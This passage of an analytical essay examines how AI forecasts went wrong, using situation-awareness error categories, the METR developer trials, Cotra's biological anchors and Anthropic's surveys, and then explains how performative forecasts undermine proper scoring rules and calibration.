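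A more serious problem is that comprehension probes may give higher scores to people who agree with the test's author. An author who thinks benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do will tend to write questions where the sceptical answer is marked correct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Marking one side's answers as correct doesn't settle these disagreements.

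As a safeguard, two specialists could review each probe, one who expects fast AI progress and one who expects slow progress. The organisers would keep the probe only if both independently gave the same answer. Probes about definitions, arithmetic and secret trial results should pass this review, but it would exclude many of the most important questions, such as whether success on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to other work. The organisers could still ask those questions, record the answers without scoring them, and later check which view led to better forecasts.

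Perception and comprehension also help less with projection over longer periods. A pilot projects a few seconds or minutes ahead, and an aircraft's speed and direction largely determine where it will be. An AI benchmark score in six months depends on models that may not exist yet, so someone with excellent perception and comprehension could still be badly wrong. Current facts may hardly help with forecasts about 2040.

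A forecaster may also succeed without much awareness. A simple rule that extends the trend from a benchmark's last two scores, using no other information, beat most individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. This could explain why probe scores were unrelated to accuracy, if that turned out to be the case.

### Would the probes predict accuracy?

The organisers would have to show that people who do well on perception and comprehension probes later make better forecasts about AI. Projection probes don't belong in this comparison because answering one, such as a question about a score in six months, is already forecasting. A correlation with accuracy would show only that people who forecast well on some questions also forecast well on others.

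A panel of 12 is far too small to test the probes. With 12 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.58 to be statistically significant, about three times as large as the correlation for current affairs in IARPA's tournament. The organisers would need about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. LEAP is large enough, and the Forecasting Research Institute already surveys its members every month, so it could add a few probes to each round. A small panel could then use the probes that worked.

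The probes would also have to provide information beyond what easier ways of identifying good forecasters provide, such as checking past accuracy. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the two groups remained more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years.

AI forecasters could also take a general test of forecasting skill. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. It reports that test scores explain 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy on a wide range of events. A superforecaster's blog post of the same name gives a lower figure of more than 60%, and about 40% for the reasoning tasks alone.

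If a general test explains that much, probes about AI may have little left to explain. But according to the blog post, the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than at identifying the best. Members of a small expert panel are presumably not among the worst, so differences in what they know about AI might matter more. The general test also can't show what a forecaster got wrong about a particular question.

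A convincing study would follow these steps:

1. Give the probes and the general test to about 200 panelists, and record their past accuracy.
2. Wait six to twelve months for a varied set of new AI questions to resolve, all with fixed deadlines.
3. Check whether the probe scores improve predictions of who was accurate, compared with past accuracy and the general test alone.
4. Check whether they predict accuracy on AI questions better than accuracy on, say, elections.

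If the probes predicted both kinds of accuracy equally well, they would probably be measuring intelligence or diligence rather than awareness of AI.

The organisers will want to drop probes that don't predict anything, but with 150 probes, some will seem to work by chance. They should choose the best ones using one group of forecasters and test them on another. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) took this approach, selecting informative reasoning tests and then checking them on a second, independent dataset.

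Even a strong correlation would not prove that knowing the facts improves forecasts, since people who follow AI closely may also work harder on their forecasts. To separate these explanations, the organisers could take the panelists who missed a relevant fact, tell a randomly chosen half the right answer, and tell the others an equally interesting but irrelevant fact. If the first half then made clearly more accurate forecasts, learning the relevant fact had helped. If both halves did equally well, teaching forecasters more such facts would probably not help.

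## When forecasts of AI failed, what kind of error was it?

Anyone explaining the errors in AI forecasts made between 2020 and 2026 has to work backwards from the forecasts, the outcomes and the reasons people wrote down at the time, because nobody gave the forecasters situation awareness probes. Accident investigators have the same problem and can use Endsley's classification of errors.

### Endsley's classification

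The classification sorts errors by level of situation awareness: perception (lacking a fact or having it wrong), comprehension (misunderstanding a fact) or projection (misjudging what happens next).

*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) applied it to incidents that German hospital staff had reported anonymously in 2013. The examples below come from those reports.

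| Level | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Information hard to detect | Noise in intensive care drowned out an emergency doctor's beeper |
| Perception | Failure to monitor | Staff moved a patient without a monitor and found very low blood pressure on arrival |
| Perception | Misperception | Someone used a starch solution that looked like saline |
| Comprehension | Wrong mental model | Staff gave two oral drugs through a vein |
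| Comprehension | Over-reliance on default values | A patient got ketamine at the usual strength, 50 times the strength intended |
| Projection | Missing mental model | An anaesthetist did not expect a scar on the windpipe to make intubation difficult |
| Projection | Over-projection of current trends | An operation was going well until bone cement made the patient's heart fail |

Two experts read each report, identified the critical action, and judged whether poor awareness had led to it. They judged that it had in 163 of the 200 cases. Of these awareness errors, 47% concerned perception, 39% comprehension and 15% projection. In an earlier analysis of 143 aviation incidents, the shares were 76%, 20% and 3%.

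Projection errors make up a small share partly because, when one error caused another, the experts counted only the more basic one. If a doctor doesn't attach an oxygen monitor and then fails to realise that the patient is short of oxygen, that counts as a perception error. The rule is sensible because fixing the first mistake would probably have prevented the second.

The experts initially agreed in 90% of cases on whether there had been an error, but in only 67% on its level. Their kappa for the level was 0.48, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Most reports were too short to establish the level. For example, an anaesthetist might miss a drop in blood pressure because there is no sensor in the artery. The information was unavailable, but the anaesthetist may have left the sensor out because of a poor understanding of the patient's condition. Schulz and colleagues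 also warn that it is easy in hindsight to say what someone should have known.

These difficulties also apply to AI forecasts. Another difficulty is that Endsley's list includes projecting a trend too far but omits expecting a trend to slow down when it doesn't, which has been the more common mistake about AI.

### Out of date, or too early to know?

The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, look at first like a clear case of poor perception. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most thought this would happen after 2030. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team.

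The institute describes this both as an underestimate of current capabilities, which would be a perception error, and as something AI achieved in the months after the survey, which would be a projection error. The projection error would be large, since participants put an event that was months away at least five years in the future. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so the ability may have existed for a while before anyone measured it. If so, participants could not have looked it up.

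The mistake affected their estimates of danger. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people, and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. A forecaster who gave both figures cannot have put the chance of AI matching the virologists above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. That forecaster should have raised the estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% on learning that AI had matched them, unless the early success made the forecaster doubt that the test was a good sign of danger.

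### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR's 2025 trial of programmers provides better evidence of a perception error, because the programmers who made the error had just done the work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

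| | Effect of AI on time taken | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

At the end, the developers still thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time, even though the times they had recorded for each task were evidence against this.

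The outside experts made a different kind of mistake. They knew how the trial worked but could not observe its result. Earlier experiments had found that AI made people 21% or 56% faster, but on artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server. The developers in METR's trial worked on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for changes. Experts who relied on the earlier results may have had the right facts but misjudged how far they applied, which would be a comprehension error.

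METR (2026) no longer found the slowdown in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new developers were an estimated 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower).

METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants didn't submit some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. METR concluded that AI was likely making developers faster by early 2026, but could not say by how much.

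METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimate of how much it increased the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. This may be because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate chart for a minor project. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR found public examples of work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

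METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for the mistake. They may also have corrected too much, or their work may have suited AI less well.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from this figure that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

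To forecast how quickly AI will speed up its own development, people need to start from an estimate of how much it helps researchers now. That estimate is so uncertain that it is hard to tell a perception error from a projection error. The AI 2027 team first concluded that they had overestimated AI's help to researchers, and then, after METR's October 2026 report on Anthropic, that they had underestimated it.

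### Dividing an error in two

Arithmetic can sometimes separate an error in a forecast's starting point from an error in its growth rate. AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2025 by almost half. The organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion was outdated because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion.

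Revenue at the end of the year is the starting figure multiplied by growth, so the errors in those two numbers multiply as well. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each error can be given a share of the total.

| | Starting revenue | Growth over the year | Final revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | $4.7 billion | 3.40 times | $16 billion |
| Outcome | $6.4 billion | 4.75 times | $30.4 billion |
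| Outcome divided by forecast | 1.36 | 1.40 | 1.90 |
| Natural logarithm of that ratio | 0.309 | 0.333 | 0.642 |
| Share of the error | 48% | 52% | 100% |

In dollars, each mistake's share of the gap depends on which is corrected first. Correcting the starting figure first raises the forecast to $21.8 billion and closes 40% of the gap, while correcting it second closes 56%.

The 48% share assumes that respondents started from the figure they were given, but some may not have. Epoch AI read 33 respondents' written explanations and found that many expected revenue to double or triple. Doubling or tripling the $4.7 billion they were given produces $9.4 billion to $14.1 billion, which is below the median forecast. Starting from $6.4 billion produces $12.8 billion to $19.2 billion, a range that includes the median. If everyone had started from the higher figure, the whole error would have come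 from their growth forecasts. The outdated figure therefore explains between none and about half of the miss.

A correct starting point doesn't always improve a forecast. The same survey first gave 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, and the organisers raised it to about 72% only several weeks later, so some respondents reasoned from the old figure. The median forecast was still too high, and it would probably have been even higher with better information, because the outdated figure partly offset respondents' excessive optimism.

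### Misunderstanding what the facts meant

Todd has said that his early forecasts, including the one for FrontierMath, were too low partly because he hadn't fully appreciated that progress was steady on a logarithmic curve. This was a comprehension error, since he knew the scores. On such a curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had in effect treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

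A score can't keep doubling once it passes 50%, so near the top it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved). The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that trend to mid-September 2026 would have given about 68% if the score kept gaining percentage points at the same rate, and about 89% if the odds kept growing by the same factor each month. The second figure is much closer to the 94% that AI had reached by then.

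But this works only if the forecaster chooses the right starting point for the trend as well as reading the curve correctly. Starting from o3's score of about 24% in late December 2024, the two methods give 53% and 54%, both far too low.

Todd's second reason is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older, slower trend. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two. If the two trends seemed equally likely, halfway was a reasonable middle estimate, so this is a projection error only in hindsight. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to further acceleration, which is a clearer mistake.

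He says he had corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. That fits his diagnosis, though forecasts for 2026 also become easier as the year approaches.

AI Digest's respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Epoch AI looked at the reasons a few dozen of them had given. Many understood what the benchmark measured but wrongly expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, for fear that strong hacking skills would bring more scrutiny.

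### Overestimating AI's help in the laboratory

Not all comprehension errors made forecasters too pessimistic about AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a trial. In the trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them had the internet, and half also had AI models from the summer of 2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards.

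The forecasters could be wrong about how well beginners would do on their own, how much AI would help them, or both. The same logarithmic method gives the share of each group's error that came from misjudging how well beginners would do on their own.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio | Share of error about unaided beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 74% |
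| Superforecasters' median | 8.2% | 16.2% | 2.0 | 19% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 36% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | |

The virologists had the least accurate forecasts, mostly because they overestimated how well beginners would do. They may have forgotten how hard the work is to learn. They expected AI to help less, in relative terms, than any other group did. A reader who saw only the accuracy ranking might wrongly conclude that they were the most naive about AI.

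The groups of forecasters were small, and the ratios compare group medians rather than individual answers. Only about five people in the trial succeeded without AI and four with it, too few to rule out that AI doubled a beginner's chances. The trial shows much more clearly that the forecasters expected too many beginners to succeed.

Together with the virology test, this result suggests that forecasters can underestimate what AI knows while overestimating what people can do with that knowledge. It also makes another apparent error harder to interpret. Most of AI Digest's respondents had not expected OpenAI's rating for biological and similar risks to rise to "high". One way for a model to qualify for that rating was to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met that standard and that the respondents had underestimated AI's abilities. Both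 findings could be right, because GPT-5.2 is newer than the models in Active Site's trial, but a company's risk rating and a laboratory trial measure help differently.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Long-range forecasts leave the most room for projection errors. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a model that became one of the best-known forecasts of when AI would match human abilities. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using five "biological anchors", which are comparisons with nature such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow, counting better algorithms as extra computation because they reduce the amount a task needs. The forecast was the date when the available computation would reach the amount required, with a median in the 2050s.

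Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox to compare the forecast's inputs with later data from Epoch AI.

| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies' willingness to spend on computing | Close |
| Fall in the price of computation | Close |
| Length of training runs | Left out, though runs got longer |
| Progress in algorithms | Far too low: about 1.3 times a year, compared with 3 times |

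Cotra correctly anticipated the enormous investment in data centres, which was probably the more surprising prediction in 2020. The error in forecasting algorithmic progress outweighed this because it compounds. Over five years, a 1.3-fold improvement each year makes each operation 3.7 times as useful, while a 3-fold improvement each year makes it 243 times as useful. The true rate is uncertain, but even a 2-fold improvement each year, the low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, would make each operation 32 times as useful.

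Suppose an ability requires a million times as much effective computation as today, and physical computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, as Epoch AI estimates. The ability is then nine years away at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, but less than six at Epoch AI's.

Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper about image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, fell by a factor of about 44. It halved every 16 months, which is progress of 1.7 times a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but would have to solve several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement, to build a general system. The adjustment was reasonable, but it made the forecast worse. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for 31% of the gap between 1.3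 and 3. The difference between the paper's rate and 3 accounts for the other 69%.

Later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while AI companies were working on much harder problems.

Cotra's error is therefore difficult to classify. The model's final answer is a projection, but it went wrong because of an estimate of how fast algorithms were improving. If algorithms were already improving threefold each year by 2020, Cotra lacked a fact about the present, or misunderstood what AlexNet could show about it. Under the rule Schulz and colleagues used, that would count as an error of perception or comprehension. The error was purely one of projection only if progress sped up after 2020. Cotra knew where the model was weakest, and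 wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input.

The headline date has not been tested, since AI that matches humans at everything has not arrived. The judgement in Astral Codex Ten that the 2050s is about twenty years too late rests on newer forecasts. Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040 by 2022. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson added to the model the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

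### Agreeing about the present and disagreeing about the future

Two surveys by Anthropic suggest that outdated facts are not the only reason forecasters disagree. If they were, forecasters would disagree as much about what AI can do now as about what it will do later. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's staff with the US public. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults answered in August 2026.

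| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do this by 2027 | 38% | 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |

TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* gives the figures for scientific studies and argues that inside access to AI models can't explain the gap. If it did, the staff should also have had a higher opinion of what AI can do today.

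That argument is good but not conclusive. Two groups can answer in the same proportions and still hold different beliefs, because a yes-or-no question doesn't show how close people think AI is to doing the task. An employee who answers "not yet" may have watched a model almost succeed last week, while a member of the public who gives the same answer may think success is decades away. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public think AI will never manage it, compared with no more than 2% of the staff.

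The two groups also disagree about how much time AI saves today. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. METR's trial is a reason to doubt both figures, but people who feel that AI has already transformed their work may find rapid progress easier to imagine. Among the public, experience with AI does seem to matter. The survey asked about eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Of those who had never used AI tools, 28% expected AI to be capable of at least seven by 2030, compared with 56% of those who regularly used AI at work. At Anthropic the figure was 96%, so ordinary use of AI explains only part of the gap between the two groups.

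Nobody knows yet which group is right about 2030. The public's expectations can change. When the polling company repeated the Nobel question with 7,613 adults in September, 44% said yes.

The staff and the public disagreed mostly about how fast AI will improve, and less about the effects of that improvement. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

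In a small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, while ten superforecasters gave 8%. When told to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, both groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

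The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on whether the world would see extreme events, such as a disaster as bad as Covid-19 or a doubling of global energy use in a single year. For every such event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When both groups assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, their estimates rose by similar proportions but stayed far apart, because doubling an 18% risk adds 18 percentage points and doubling a 0.5% risk adds half a point.

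## What happens to calibration when a forecast changes the outcome?

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome, as with a forecast of rain. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event. A widely read forecast that AI will soon replace translators may be performative, because it could lead students to choose other courses and companies to stop hiring. When a forecast is performative, a proper scoring rule can reward forecasters for saying things they don't believe, and a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but useless.

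### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton named the best-known version of this problem in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is an invented bank that is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues frighten other depositors, and the bank fails within two days. The rumour was false at first, but it led to the withdrawals that made it true. Merton points out that astronomers don't have this problem, because predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

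Merton worried that someone whose forecast causes a collapse can then cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along. His main example was racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many of them with little work except strikebreaking. In industries where unions admitted them, strikebreaking by Black workers almost disappeared. A good way to expose a self-fulfilling forecast is to stop acting on it and see whether it still comes true.

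In a footnote, Merton describes the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that fails because people react to it. Most writers now call this a self-defeating forecast. For example, drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may take another route and leave the road clear.

### When a published forecast can still come true

According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible. A forecaster could allow for the public's reaction, but the public would then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on. Two papers in 1954 showed that public forecasts can often be accurate despite this problem. Herbert Simon's was about election polls, and *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) was about market prices.

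Let p be the published forecast and f(p) the probability of the event once people have reacted to the forecast. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, in which case mathematicians call p a fixed point of f. If f changes smoothly with p, at least one such forecast exists. The resulting probability can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at one of those values or somewhere between them. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once.

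In an invented example of Simon's case, a candidate would win 54% of the vote if nobody published a poll. The candidate loses half a point for every point above 50% that a published poll shows, because some supporters feel safe and stay at home. If a pollster publishes 54%, the candidate will win 52%, but if the pollster publishes 52.7%, the candidate will win about 52.7%, as forecast.

However, the pollster has to know how voters will react. If only half of them believe the poll, the correct figure is 53.2%. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, raises this problem with the 1954 results, arguing that a correct forecast may exist even if no forecaster can find it. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* describes a continuing dispute over whether polls usually help the leading or the trailing candidate. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability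 of economic events*, adds that in an uncertain economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

The argument also fails if the reaction changes abruptly at some forecast value. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the wave, and any other forecast lets it happen, so no forecast can be correct.

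Perdomo proves that forecasters can still be calibrated in such cases if they choose their forecasts partly at random. Suppose a forecaster faces many similar outbreaks and tosses a coin each time to decide between publishing 50% and 50.1%. A wave will follow about half the forecasts, so an evaluator who rounds to whole percentages will find perfect calibration. But the forecasts are useless as estimates of risk, since a wave always follows a forecast of 50% and never follows one of 50.1%.

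### A forecast that makes the event more likely

Suppose an analyst publishes a probability p that a chain of shops will go bankrupt. Suppliers who read a gloomy forecast demand payment sooner, which makes bankruptcy more likely. If the actual probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6p, the forecast matches it only when p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5.

For a single event, the expected Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the resulting probability, plus the event's inherent uncertainty:

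expected Brier score = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

| Published forecast | Resulting probability | Squared gap | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only calibrated forecast gets the worst expected score. An analyst who wants the best expected score will say 0% or 100%, although either forecast will differ from the actual probability by 20 percentage points. Forecasters normally can't affect how uncertain the outcome is, but here an extreme forecast reduces that uncertainty, which improves the expected score by more than the miscalibration worsens it. Both extremes also get the same expected score, so the analyst has no scoring incentive to choose 0%, which probably saves the company,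 over 100%, which probably ruins it.

Perdomo gives a more extreme example, in which the resulting probability is always one percentage point from the forecast, toward 50%. Forecasts of about 50% can be calibrated, but their expected score is 0.25, the worst possible in this case. A forecast of 0% or 100% has an expected score of 0.01.

### A warning that people heed

Now suppose a health agency forecasts outbreaks of a disease, and more people get vaccinated when the forecast is higher. The probability of an outbreak becomes 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is the forecast probability. If the agency forecasts 0%, nobody gets vaccinated and the chance of an outbreak is 80%. If it forecasts 80%, the chance falls to 32%.

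An evaluator who looked at 100 forecasts that each gave an 80% chance of an outbreak would find about 32 outbreaks and conclude that the agency was overconfident by about 48 percentage points. The average Brier score would be about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Yet the warnings would have prevented about 48 outbreaks that would have happened if the agency had forecast 0%. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the same problem, in which a disease forecast may look wrong in hindsight largely because officials acted on it.

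The agency gets its best expected Brier score by forecasting 50%, which is also the only forecast that stays correct after the public reacts to it, so the Brier score doesn't reward misreporting here. But that expected score is 0.25, the same as for someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. The agency may therefore be unable to show any skill even if it understands the disease and the public's reaction perfectly.

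A forecast of 100% would prevent the most outbreaks, but its expected score is 0.80. An agency that always said 100% would also lose the public's trust, and its warnings would then prevent fewer outbreaks than the formula suggests. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on forecasts that change outcomes, distinguishes between making accurate predictions and steering events towards a particular outcome. Evaluators need to decide which they want from a forecaster.

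### Several forecasts that would all be correct

Sometimes more than one forecast would be calibrated if published. Suppose that publishing a probability p of a bank run makes the actual probability 3p² − 2p³. A forecast of 0% reassures depositors, so there is no run, while a forecast of 100% sends them all to the bank and makes a run certain. A forecast of 50% makes the probability 50%. All three forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so the forecaster can't use calibration to choose which to publish.

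The forecast of 50% is unstable. If the forecaster publishes 55%, the probability rises to about 57%. Publishing that figure raises it to 61%, and further updates push it towards 100%. Starting from 45%, the same process leads to 0%. The Brier score favors 0% and 100% over 50% because both earn a perfect score of zero, but one outcome saves the bank and the other destroys it, so someone has to choose between them for other reasons.

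*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a bank run in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the probability they produce. However, a forecast of 100% gets the best expected Brier score, although it makes the probability of a run 94.6%. Its expected score is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% (lower is better). An expert paid only for accuracy would therefore forecast 100%, probably causing a run.

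### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine learning researchers took up the subject because companies use predictive models to make decisions about people. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two standards for a good model, which also apply to human forecasts.

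A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that followed. It is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when each possible forecast is scored on the outcomes it would lead to. For the chain of shops, 50% is stable, while 0% and 100% are optimal. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) points out that stability can be judged in hindsight, whereas optimality depends on what would have happened under other forecasts. An evaluator with only a list of forecasts and outcomes can check stability but not optimality.

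Forecasters can often reach a stable forecast by trial and error. They publish a forecast, see how people react, and publish the resulting probability as their next forecast. If the health agency started at 80%, its next forecasts would be 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, and they would gradually settle at 50%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this process as a loop in which developers fit a model and the world then changes in response.

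Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges if the reaction to the forecast is weak enough and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. Otherwise it can go on forever. For example, if a forecast of p made the true probability 1 − p, a forecaster who started at 80% would alternate between 80% and 20%. They also show that stable and optimal forecasts are close together when the forecast's influence is weak. When its influence is stronger, the two can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can have the worst possible expected score.

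### Can a better scoring rule solve the problem?

Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a different proper scoring rule could restore the incentive to forecast honestly, which they define as giving a forecast that matches what the forecaster believes once it is public. A rule is strictly proper if, when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, only the forecaster's true belief gets the best expected score. For every such rule, they found ways people could react to a forecast that would make the forecast with the best expected score dishonest, even when exactly one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly honest, unless it is 0% or 100%.

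The exaggeration can be small, though. For a single event under the Brier score, the best forecast satisfies

p − f(p) = s × (p − 0.5)

unless it is 0% or 100%. Here s is the slope of the reaction, the number of points by which the probability rises when the forecast rises by one point. The gap is never more than half the slope. Suppose the slope is 0.1 and the self-consistent forecast is 90%. The best forecast is then 95%, which makes the probability 90.5%, but it improves the expected score only from 0.090 to 0.088. If the reaction follows a straight line with a slope above 0.5, as it does for the chain of shops, the best forecast is always 0% or 100%.

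For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues designed scoring rules that make the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as the organisers want, but the penalties become very uneven. To keep the error below about 0.7 percentage points when the slope is 0.5, the penalty for the same small mistake has to be about 360 times as large at 67% as at 50%. For questions with three or more possible answers, they proved that no proper scoring rule can guarantee nearly honest forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes simpler rules that discourage manipulation, but also only for yes-or-no questions.

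Boeken and colleagues suggest penalising only miscalibration, so that forecasters gain nothing by making events more predictable. This requires several outcomes for the same forecast. If a forecaster gives n similar events the probability p and a share r of them happen, the penalty is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

The last term corrects for luck. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 70% chance and 12 happen. The penalty is 0.010 − 0.013, or about −0.003, so there is no sign of miscalibration. For the chain of shops, the expected penalty would be 0 for a forecast of 50% and 0.04 for a forecast of 0% or 100%, so the forecaster would do best by forecasting honestly.

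This method is hard to use for AI, where most questions resolve only once and few are alike. It also doesn't measure discrimination, so all three correct forecasts in the bank example would get the same perfect score.

### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can often avoid the problem by making a separate forecast for each possible response. In the Covid example, no single probability of a wave could be correct, but the forecaster could say that the chance is 0% with social distancing and 100% without it. Both statements remain true whatever officials decide. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures for several levels of future emissions.

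Boeken and colleagues show that this works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely by affecting whether the condition is met. If a frightening forecast also persuades people to stay at home voluntarily, the chance of a wave without official distancing depends on the forecast too. The forecaster would then need to include voluntary behaviour in the condition.

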